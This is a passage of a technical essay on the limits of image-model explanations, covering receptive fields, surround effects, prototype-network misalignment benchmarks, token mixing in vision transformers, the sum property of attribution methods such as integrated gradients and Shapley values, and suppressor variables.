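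The unevenness arises because some pixels have more routes through the network than others. In a one-dimensional network with three layers, kernels of width 3 and every weight equal to 1, seven pixels can reach the output, and the number of routes from each is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers *n* grows, the profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows only in proportion to √*n*, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to *n*. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as the same set of weights in every layer, but Luo and colleagues found nearly the same shape in randomly weighted networks that set negative values to zero.

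They also measured a network that labels the parts of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards, when it covered roughly 7 percent of the theoretical area.

This is only partly reassuring for someone reading a heat map. Each output cell of the street-scene network represents a patch 16 pixels wide, but even the effective field was about nine times as wide, and training had widened it. The derivative also describes only small changes to single pixels. Weak influences from thousands of pixels can add up, and a large change can have an effect that the derivative doesn't predict. An auditor can rule out influence on a cell only from pixels outside the theoretical field, which in many deep networks covers the whole photograph.

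In a vision transformer, each position can draw on the whole photograph from the first layer. The network cuts the photograph into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In every self-attention layer, it compares the tokens with one another and updates each by adding a weighted mix of information from all of them. The weights depend on what the tokens contain, so a patch of sky may contribute a lot to the token for a bird's head in one photograph and almost nothing in another. After many such layers, an explanation can still highlight the token's position in the grid, but the token's numbers may describe other parts of the photograph.

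### Surround effects in network units

The wiring determines which pixels can affect a unit, but not how they affect it. To study these effects, Pan and colleagues repeated the classic experiments on V1 neurons using units from VGG16 and AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. They trained both networks to classify photographs.

For each unit, Pan and colleagues searched through 12 orientations and 24 stripe widths for the grating that gave the strongest response. They enlarged a patch of that grating to find the unit's summation field, as physiologists had done in monkeys, and called that area the centre. The surround ran from just beyond the centre to the edge of the theoretical receptive field. In their tests with gratings, they left out units that barely responded and those whose centre filled less than 30 or more than 70 percent of the theoretical field. About half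 of the units in the later layers remained.

In most layers, a surround grating suppressed the response most, on average, when its stripes had the same orientation as those in the centre. Suppression was stronger in late layers than in early ones.

Many late units respond to patterns more complicated than stripes, so Pan and colleagues also searched for patterns in two steps. First, with the surround grey, an algorithm adjusted the pixels in the centre 500 times, each time in the direction that raised the response. Then, with this centre fixed, the algorithm adjusted only the surround, either to lower the response as far as possible or to raise it. In most layers, the most suppressive surround resembled the centre more than the most supportive surround did, both in colour and in features that another network detected. Around a swirl, for example, the most suppressive pattern could be several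 more swirls.

In the later layers of VGG16, the most suppressive surround also tended to change when the researchers changed the centre, as it does in V1. This surprised them because earlier successful models of the effect had combined centre and surround nonlinearly, for example by division, and these networks contain no explicit division. They explain it with a small model. Two early units, A and B, respond to different patterns, and neither responds to the other's. Each has a value of 1 when its own pattern fills the centre and loses 0.8 when it fills the surround. A later unit adds the two values after the network has set negatives to zero, with a larger weight for A. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, the outputs are as follows.

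| Centre | Surround | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | Empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern A | Pattern A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pattern A | Pattern B | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Pattern B | Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pattern B | Pattern A | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pattern B | Pattern B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A surround that doesn't match the centre only pushes an already inactive unit below zero, which has no effect on the later unit. When the centre is empty, neither surround changes the output. So two ordinary stacked layers are enough to produce a purely modulatory influence.

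Pan and colleagues repeated the experiments on an untrained network. They found no relation between the best centre and the most suppressive surround, and the search produced only noise. The untrained network had the same wiring and theoretical receptive fields as the trained one, so training must have produced the preference for matching surrounds.

The resemblance to V1 has limits. Some units responded to the surround alone, so the centre and surround were not fully separate. In V1, patches in line with the central stripes suppress a neuron most, but in the networks the patches' location made little difference. Low contrast enlarges the summation field in V1, but only one layer of VGG16 clearly showed this. Subtraction described the units better than division, especially in early layers, although it did not account for everything. Many individual units had noisy responses and showed little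 or no effect of similarity.

The surround can be essential to a unit's strongest responses even if it matters little for most of its other responses. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, trained networks to predict how about 600 V1 neurons in two macaques responded to tens of thousands of photographs. Information from inside the receptive field mattered most for predicting a neuron's overall pattern of responses, but the networks needed the surround to predict its peak responses. An auditor who checks only how well a highlighted region accounts for a score on average could miss this kind of influence.

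### Measuring spatial misalignment

Sacha and colleagues developed a benchmark for this problem in the prototype networks that draw boxes on photographs of birds. A prototype is a list of numbers that describes a small piece of a training photograph. The network turns a new photograph into a grid of cells and compares each cell with each prototype. In ProtoPNet the comparison is

similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + η))

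where *d* is the distance between the cell's numbers and the prototype's, and η is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when *d* is zero. The highest similarity anywhere in the grid is the prototype's activation. The network counts it as evidence for the prototype's own species and, with a smaller weight, against the others. To draw the box, the network enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, so the box has the same weakness as a Grad-CAM heat map.

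Sacha and colleagues define spatial misalignment as the largest change in the similarity map that any alteration outside the highlighted pixels can cause:

Δ = max ‖*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x̄*)‖

Here *s*(*x*) is the similarity map for the original photograph and *x̄* is any version with the same highlighted pixels. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the highlighted region can affect the match. Testing every version is impossible, so the benchmark searches for one that weakens the match. An algorithm takes the prototype with the highest activation, calculates how each pixel affects that activation, and shifts only the pixels outside the box in the direction that lowers it. It does this 40 times, in steps of at most 0.01 and with a limit of 0.4 on the total change.

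The benchmark compares the photograph before and after the attack in three ways, apart from accuracy.

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the percentage of the prototype's activation that the attack removes.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other species that have a higher activation.

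The researchers tested four networks on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. They also retrained each network with a remedy, and the table includes the version they judged best overall.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet with remedy | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5, 74.0 |
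| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| TesNet with remedy | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6, 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoPool with remedy | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2, 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoTree with remedy | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9, 78.0 |

TesNet lost much less activation than ProtoPNet even without the remedy. Sacha and colleagues think the main reason is that TesNet measures similarity by projecting a cell's numbers onto the prototype instead of by distance. Removing the special terms from TesNet's training objective hardly changed its scores on the benchmark. The size of the receptive field probably matters too. ProtoPNet lost only 7.0 percent of its activation when they built it on VGG16 instead of the deeper ResNet34, and they attribute the difference to VGG16's narrower field.

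A model's decision can change even when a prototype's activation stays nearly the same. ProtoTree's activation fell by 6.5 percent, while its accuracy fell by 12.1 points. The attack targets a single prototype, but the altered pixels can also affect the others, and the decision depends on all of them. An auditor therefore needs to check the model's decision as well as the activation score for the highlighted region.

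### Training the network to rely on the box

The remedy combines an alignment loss with masking augmentation. The alignment loss is a penalty during training. The network processes each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted pixels masked, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. Masking augmentation takes about half of the training photographs and covers one to six random rectangles in each with grey or noise.

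Neither masking nor the alignment loss is reliably sufficient by itself. For ProtoPNet on birds, masking alone reduced the activation loss from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy under attack to 77.0 percent. The strongest alignment loss alone reduced the activation loss to 2.9 percent, but accuracy under attack was 66.5 percent, slightly worse than with no remedy. On cars, masking alone left the activation loss at about 28 percent. The strongest alignment loss alone reduced it to 1.7 percent, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 78 percent. Combining the two reduced the activation loss to 1.3 percent and raised accuracy under attack to 86.4 percent.

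Masking itself adds almost no training time, but the second pass through the network makes training about 40 percent longer on average. ProtoPool improved the least with the remedy, perhaps because its similarity function already favours sharply localized matches. The improvements in the other networks are unlikely to come from training on the kind of changes used in the test, because the training used masks and noise while the test used patterns that an algorithm designed for each photograph.

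The attack shows that pixels outside the highlighted region can affect the activation, but not that the original background contributed to the original match. It finds at least one change to those pixels, within the limit, that lowers the activation, so the measured drop is a lower bound on the largest drop such changes could cause.

A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm follows the local slope at each step and can miss a more damaging change elsewhere. The attack leaves the box intact, so it can also miss redundant influence, where either the box or its surroundings alone would be enough to produce the activation.

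### Leakage in vision transformers

The last of these problems seems to affect transformers. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) ran the same benchmark on ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. Its activation fell by only 2.9 percent and its accuracy fell from 85.4 to 82.8 percent, but the box moved about as much as ProtoPNet's. They concluded that ProtoViT was at least as robust as the convolutional networks but "not entirely immune" to misalignment.

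In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested ProtoViT on 200 bird photographs. They replaced the pixels of a highlighted part with the average colour and measured how much evidence the network still assigned to that part. ProtoViT kept 82.5 percent of it. When they removed all the other parts instead, the evidence changed by only 9.8 percent. These results suggest that either the part or the rest of the photograph could supply most of the evidence on its own. That would explain why the attack that left the box intact had little effect.

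Some of the remaining evidence may come from the average-coloured patch itself, which has a shape and an edge. Tomczyk and colleagues also built a network in which no other part of the image can contribute. It still kept 5.9 percent of the evidence, which is too little to explain ProtoViT's figure.

They also ran a more drastic test, which they call an isolation audit. For each highlighted region, they deleted the tokens for all other patches, so attention could use only information from that region.

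| Network (all transformers) | Normal accuracy (%) | Regions isolated (%) | Isolated and partly retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

With 200 species, 0.7 percent is close to guessing. Tomczyk and colleagues interpret the losses as dependence on evidence from elsewhere in the image, but at least two other causes contribute. Isolated regions are unlike anything in these networks' training data, and PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy once its last layers were retrained on them. The regions may also contain too little information. ProtoViT reached 44.8 percent when the researchers gave it the body parts from their own method instead of its usual small patches. The figures after retraining are a fairer test of how well a design can work without the rest of the image, but they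 describe an altered network rather than the one that made the original decisions.

The mixing is already present in the general-purpose transformers that researchers use to build such classifiers. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as wing colour, from the tokens of one body part. They then measured how much more accurate the predictions were when the tokens came from the part being described than when they came from other parts. For DINOv3, a recent general-purpose model, the difference on birds was only 0.019 on a scale where perfect prediction is 1. Tokens from the head predicted the colour of the wing almost as well as tokens from the wing did.

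Head and wing colours often go together in real birds, which complicates this result. Aniraj and colleagues repeated the measurement with attention confined to one part at a time, so that any remaining overlap had to come from the birds themselves. The difference rose to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. These figures establish that the tokens contain information from elsewhere on the object, but not whether a particular classifier uses it.

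The mixing could have medical consequences in chest X-rays, for example if a network recognizes a collapsed lung by the drainage tube doctors have already inserted. For a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the radiologists' markings in 53 percent of cases. Confining attention raised this to 62 percent.

Several newer designs restrict what each part of the explanation can depend on. *ProtoMask* (2025) cuts the photograph into segments and processes each as a separate small image. Aniraj and colleagues use one transformer to find the parts and another to process each part alone, which roughly doubles the computation. On the X-rays, overlap was 76 percent for their best version and 58 percent for a version with only the first transformer. With soft boundaries that let a little information through, overlap dropped to 28 percent.

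Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into up to six parts. It processes each part alone and each pair of parts together, and its score for a species is the exact sum of the resulting terms. If the head and wing matter in combination, the explanation includes that influence as a term for the pair. Isolating the parts lowered accuracy only slightly, to 91.9 percent from 92.6 percent for the same network with unrestricted attention. The contribution calculated for each part also predicted the effect of removing that part much better than in the other networks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34 (1 would mean the same order every time).

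Designs that find their own parts still allow outside influence, but in a more limited way. Both two-stage transformers and IsoPartFormer decide where a part begins and ends from features computed over a wider area, so a change elsewhere can move the boundary. IsoPartFormer also weights each part by its share of the bird's total area. If a branch hides half of the wing, the head's share goes up, so its evidence gets more weight even though the head's pixels haven't changed.

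## If attribution scores add up to the output, is anything left out?

Many attribution methods give ordinary networks an exact sum like IsoPartFormer's. Their scores have the sum property, which as a formula is

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φ_i is the attribution score of feature *i* and *d* is the number of features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this property as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". That cautious description is closer to the truth than the one in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which says the property ensures a "complete accounting" of the change in output.

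### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves every feature gradually from its baseline value to its actual value and tracks how much each one changes the output on the way. The score of feature *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

- x_i − x′_i is the distance that feature *i* moves.
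- α is the position on a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1).
- ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes with feature *i* at that position, with the other features held still.
- The integral averages this rate over the whole line.

The scores have the sum property because, over any tiny step along the line, the change in the output is the sum of each feature's rate times its movement. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′).

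In the lending example, the score is 10 × income / (1 + debt), and income and debt both move from 0 to 1. At position α, the rate for income is 10 / (1 + α) and the rate for debt is −10α / (1 + α)². Their averages are 10 ln 2 = 6.93 and −10 (ln 2 − ½) = −1.93, which add up to 5.

For a real network, software approximates the integral by averaging the rates at a limited number of positions, typically 20 to 300. With only two positions, α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, the lending scores are 6.86 and −2.02. Their total is 4.83, and the auditor can tell from the shortfall that more positions are needed.

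Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a family of explanation methods. The formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- *S* is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, and the sum runs over all such sets.
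- v(S) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore the change when feature *i* joins them.
- The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if all *d* features arrive in random order.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. The lending example has only two orders.

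| Order of arrival | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Debt, then income | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | −2.5 |

Every order starts at the baseline output and ends at the full output, so the changes in each row add up to 5, and so do the averages. With many features, there are too many combinations to try. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, beyond which software has to sample or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

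Integrated gradients and Shapley values both show that the debt lowered the score, but they give different amounts. Both calculations are correct. The debt lowers the score by 5 points only when there is income to divide, so the two features cause the loss jointly, and each method has its own rule for splitting it.

### Different scores with the same total

An explanation that assigns 5 to income and 0 to debt also adds up to 5, so it has the sum property even though it leaves out debt entirely. With two features, any score for income works if debt gets the remainder. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores if each pixel gets one. The sum property is a single equation, so 50,175 of those scores could take any value.

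Even carefully designed methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, produce scores of 5 and 0 if the baseline has no income but keeps the actual debt. The table gives the scores for four baselines, with income first in each pair.

| Baseline | Output minus baseline output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debt | 5 | 6.93, −1.93 | 7.5, −2.5 |
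| No income, debt of 1 | 5 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| No income, debt of 3 | 5 | 3.47, 1.53 | 3.75, 1.25 |
| Income of 1, no debt | −5 | 0, −5 | 0, −5 |

Without income, the lender's score is always 0, so the total is 5 for each of the first three baselines. Yet the debt appears harmful with the first baseline, irrelevant with the second and helpful with the third. All three results are correct for their own baselines, since a debt of 1 is worse than none and better than 3. Someone who receives only the scores and their total can't tell which baseline produced them.

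A feature can get a score of zero even if it differs from its baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 and 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, because the second is larger at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input, so changing it slightly has no effect. But if the second number were 0, the output would also be 0. For the same input and baseline, Shapley values split the credit equally between the two numbers.

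Shapley values can also assign zero to a region that affects the output, because they average each region's effect over the orders in which regions can be added. Suppose a branch raises a "goldfinch" score from 0 to 2 when the bird's head is masked, and lowers it from 6 to 4 when the head is visible. The branch gets 0, the average of +2 and −2, and the head gets 4. These values add up to the output of 4, although the branch changes the score in both situations.

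### Maps without negative scores

The last step of Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) gives the usual reason, that only features with a positive influence on the class are of interest. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that leaving out this step increased the error in locating objects by 15.3 percent, and interprets negative values as a sign of confusion between several classes in the same photograph.

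Discarding those values makes sense for someone who wants to find the cat in a picture, but much less for an auditor, because a region that lowered the score then looks the same as one that did nothing.

Some versions also discard negative information earlier in the calculation. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses only positive gradients to weight the activation maps. Its developers found that a version using all gradients performed poorly compared with Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, some software labeled simply "Grad-CAM" also uses only positive gradients, so an auditor may have to read the code to know what a map omits.

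In the lending example, clipping turns the integrated gradients of 6.93 and −1.93 into 6.93 and 0. The total is now too high, which could alert an auditor. But software often rescales maps before displaying them, and if it rescales these scores to a total of 5, they become 5 and 0. Clipping and rescaling the Shapley values of 7.5 and −2.5 also gives 5 and 0. Both methods found that the debt lowered the score, but the displayed scores no longer show this, even though they pass the sum check.

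### Requiring the sum to hold for parts of the image

Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that rescaling can give practically any map the sum property. Multiplying every score by the required total divided by the current total is enough, unless the current total is zero. This works even for a map that gives every pixel the same score. The paper's supplement includes two maps that an algorithm produced for a photograph of a jellyfish. The first, fitted only to the overall total, is mostly noise. The second, fitted to the total with an added preference for smoothness, consists of patches left over from the random starting values.

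Their alternative, local completeness, applies the requirement to parts of the image as well. If some of the pixels are blacked out, the scores of the pixels still visible should add up to the model's output for the masked image minus its output for an all-black image.

The paper illustrates the idea with a photograph that has an owl in the middle. The model's response is 0.8 for the whole image and for three versions with different outer areas blacked out. If the scores of the visible pixels must add up to 0.8 in all four versions, one simple solution is to give the whole 0.8 to the central stripe, which is visible in each. The proof that everything outside this stripe must score zero assumes that no score is negative. Without that assumption, a blacked-out corner could contain scores of +0.3 and −0.3, which cancel out, and every total would still be 0.8.

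In the lending example, the scores of 5 and 0 fail local completeness. Income alone gives an output of 10, so its score should be 10. Debt alone gives 0, so its score should be 0. Together, the scores should total 5. No pair of scores can meet all three requirements, because the loss of 5 points arises only when income and debt are combined.

Haddad and colleagues expect such conflicts, so they minimize the violations instead of forbidding them. The violation for one mask is its completeness gap:

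gap = response to the masked image − sum of the visible scores

The method generates 1,000 random masks, records the model's response to each, then adjusts the scores 500 times to reduce the squared gaps, each divided by the number of visible pixels. Two small penalties favour maps that are smooth and mostly near zero. Without these penalties, the best compromise between the three lending requirements is 8.75 for income and −1.25 for debt. The debt score has the right sign again, but the two scores now add up to 7.5 instead of 5.

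Shapley values solve a closely related problem. Lundberg and Lee proved that you can calculate them by fitting scores to the model's outputs under different masks, using a particular weighting and keeping the full total exact. In the lending example, this again gives scores of 7.5 and −2.5, with a gap of 2.5 for income alone and another for debt alone. An auditor can use these gaps to detect an effect that no list of separate scores can express.

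Scores that add up to the output can also leave out redundant influence. Haddad and colleagues made an image with two identical indigo buntings side by side. The model's response was 0.9999 for the whole image, and 0.9992 and 0.9955 when only one half was visible. The scores for the two halves can't each total about 1 if together they must also total about 1. Their method still highlighted both birds. In another composite, which showed a goldfinch beside an indigo bunting, the map for "goldfinch" gave negative scores to the bunting, whose presence lowered the goldfinch probability.

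They compared the method with up to 12 others on each network. The main tests were deletion, which blacks out the highest-scoring pixels 5 percent at a time, and insertion, which starts with a black image and reveals those pixels first. With a good map, the model's confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so the further the average confidence during insertion is above the average during deletion, the better.

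| Test and network | Local completeness method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, DenseNet201 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Insertion minus deletion, ViT-Small | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| FunnyBirds overall score, ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| FunnyBirds overall score, ViT-Base | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Overlap with human outlines, ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The large margins in the first two rows are partly expected, since the method fits its scores to blacked-out images and these tests also black out pixels. The margins are smaller on FunnyBirds, which is a more independent check. It uses computer-generated birds, removes whole body parts, and trains the network on birds with missing parts so that the test images resemble its training data. The poor result on human outlines is only weak evidence against the method, because a model may rely on only part of an object, or on something beside it.

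### Could the method justify a wrong answer?

An argument for one answer isn't convincing if the same kind of argument could support a different answer equally well. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) apply this principle to heat maps in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here the heat map is the proof, and the statement is that the model detects, for example, a desk.

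To test a map, they show the model only its top-ranked pixels, with the rest grey, and average the label's probability over every possible number of visible pixels. If *g* is this average and *f* is the probability for the whole photograph, their two measures are

label support = min(g / f, 1)

soundness = min(f / g, 1)

"Label support" is what they call completeness. The formulas omit two small thresholds for labels with negligible probability. A method must produce a map for every label, and its worst label determines each score.

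For one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The table compares an earlier method with two versions of Gupta and colleagues' own, which smooth the map to different degrees.

| Map | Average for "desk" | Average for "desktop computer" | Worst label support | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
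| Earlier method | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The weakly smoothed map supports "desk" best, but the same method also more than doubles the evidence for "desktop computer". In a far more extreme case, the model gave "frog" a probability of at most one in 100,000 for a photograph of a bird, and a map made for "frog" raised the average to about 0.71. This can happen because the arrangement of grey pixels itself carries information.

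A map can also support a wrong answer by leaving out contrary evidence. Suppose a model adds feature contributions of +4, +3, −2 and −1 and answers "yes" if the total is positive. It still answers "yes" when shown only the two positive features, but "no" when shown only the two negative ones. Gupta and colleagues analyse a linear model of this sort and prove that it helps to restrict the map to an unbroken run of features. If the features are in random order and the run has a suitable length, then with high probability some run supports the right answer and none supports the wrong one.

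Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off on 1,000 photographs from ten classes. With strong smoothing, their method scored 0.84 for both label support and soundness. Weaker smoothing raised label support to 0.87 but cut soundness to 0.65. The earlier method in the table also reached 0.84 for soundness, but it returned the same map for every label, so none of its maps were built to justify a wrong one. They recommend their measures as "a sanity check rather than a proof".

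Soundness was designed to catch support for wrong labels, but it can also expose suppression from outside the highlighted region. If we use the lending score instead of a probability and show the model only the income, *g* is 10 and *f* is 5. Label support is perfect, but soundness is 0.5 because the income alone produces a higher score than the whole application. Both measures can miss redundant influence. If the goldfinch's head alone gives the same probability as the whole photograph, the map scores perfectly on both, even if the wing alone would also have been enough.

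### Scoring coverage of the predictive features

Removing the highlighted region is a better way to catch that kind of omission, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, use it in a proposal they first posted in 2023. They define completeness as coverage:

coverage = predictive information in the highlighted features / predictive information in all features

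Nobody can calculate this ratio directly, since that would require a full understanding of the model. Instead, Li and colleagues remove every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, fill the holes with estimated values, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls across a dataset. If removing map A's pixels lowers accuracy more than removing map B's, they conclude that A covers more. A method that highlights only birds' heads would do badly if the model could still recognize the birds by their wings. The test can rank methods, but it can't show that a map covers, say, 80 percent of what matters.

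The threshold depends on the scores' values, while many other tests use only their order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same order as 1, 1.1 and 100, so the order-based tests would rate both sets equally, even though the third feature accounts for half the total in the first set and about 98% in the second.

A map that highlights everything would get the best possible coverage, so Li and colleagues also measure the share of total attribution that falls on predictive features. They call this soundness, but it is a different property from the one Gupta and colleagues call soundness. On 5,000 photographs, Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the most influential area of an image, did well on coverage, while Grad-CAM did well on soundness. None of the six methods they compared was best at both.

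Li and colleagues' framework cannot represent suppression because it defines scores as zero or positive. In the experiments they set negative scores to zero, so the debt's −1.93 would be lost before the test began. "Predictive" is also narrower than "influential". A background that misleads a classifier has influenced its answers, but removing that background would raise accuracy, so the test would penalize a map for highlighting it.

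### What a sum check can reveal

A failed sum check is good evidence of a problem. One simple method multiplies each feature's value by how fast the output changes with that feature at the input, without following a path from the baseline. For the lending application, it gives 5 for income and −2.5 for debt. The total is 2.5, half of what it should be, because the rates at the end of the path differ from those along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an extreme case, in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2, the rate is zero, so the feature scores 0 even though the output rose by 1, and the sum check fails again.

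Checking the sum can also show that scores are missing from an explanation. If the explanation lists only the 6.93 for income and the auditor knows the total should be 5, the missing scores must add up to −1.93. This works only with the original scores, before any clipping or rescaling, and it gives only the net amount missing. If an explanation omits a score of +3 for a branch and −3 for the sky, the remaining scores still add up to the correct total.

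Passing the check establishes very little. Sarpong and Commey observe that when the output differs from the baseline output, the sum property alone guarantees only that at least one feature has a nonzero score. The guarantee becomes useful when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign zero to unchanged features, so the changed feature must receive the entire difference in output, as the debt does in the last row of the table of baselines.

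An auditor can use this by choosing a baseline that keeps the highlighted region unchanged and replaces only what lies outside it. The outside scores must then add up to the full effect of that replacement. Individual scores can still cancel, and a different replacement may produce a different total. The auditor can also find the total without attribution scores, by running the model on the original and altered inputs and comparing the outputs.

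## Should an explanation name a feature that only corrects the reading of another?

An auditor who compares outputs can find that a feature influenced the model even though it carries no information about what the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a signal from two measurements:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best rule is to output x1 − x2, which cancels the noise. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, x1 is 5, x2 is 2 and the output is 3. If the auditor changes x2 to 4 and leaves x1 unchanged, the output falls to 1, even though x2 alone doesn't help anyone estimate the signal.

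Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it suppresses the noise in x1. x2 changes the output even when x1 is zero, so it is a driving influence, unlike a surround that divides a neuron's response.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading equals 85, plus 0.4 times the units of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random error. A reading of 129 suggests diabetes after a breakfast with 10 units of carbohydrate (85 + 4 + 40), but not after one with 110 units (85 + 44). A good model therefore needs the carbohydrate amount as an input, even though the amount in one breakfast doesn't by itself indicate whether the patient has diabetes.

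### The case for leaving it out

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model learns to predict. By this standard, highlighting x2 is a false positive.

The argument against naming such a feature rests on how people read explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. The model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker reading. A clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, while one who knows it doesn't may reject a good model. Advice based on the explanation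 can also be wrong, since changing a suppressor may change the model's output without changing the patient's health.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether such a model "uses" x2 at all. If the noise rises from 2 to 4, x1 rises from 5 to 7, and the output is still 3. Across real cases, the output is statistically independent of x2. The auditor got a different result by changing x2 to 4 while holding x1 at 5, but those measurements belong to a different case, in which the signal is 1.

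### Which methods credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically what common methods do with a model of this kind. Their first feature is the class, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear rule weights the features in the ratio

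1 : −c s₁/s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can be larger than the weight of the informative feature.

Integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that reverses a decision) all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Deleting or shuffling the suppressor also reduced accuracy, so an auditor who judges explanations by deletion will tend to favour those that name suppressors.

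A few methods gave the correcting feature exactly zero. The simplest, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the opening example, the output equals the signal, which varies independently of x2, so x2 gets zero.

The table shows the results of several methods on that example, assuming that signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with zero mean and equal variance.

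| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 5 | −2 |
| Shapley values, missing features drawn independently | 5 | −2 |
| Shapley values, missing features estimated from known ones | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Pattern (covariance with output, divided by output variance) | 1 | 0 |

The two kinds of Shapley values for x2 have opposite signs. If x1 = 5 is the only known feature, the best estimate of the signal is 2.5, and learning that x2 is 2 raises it to 3. Learning x2 first doesn't change the estimate, so the average effect of learning x2 is 0.25. Accounting for correlations in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a suppressor gets a score of zero. Pattern does guarantee this, but it lacks the sum property because its scores add up to 1 while the output is 3.

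### Benchmarks with correlated backgrounds

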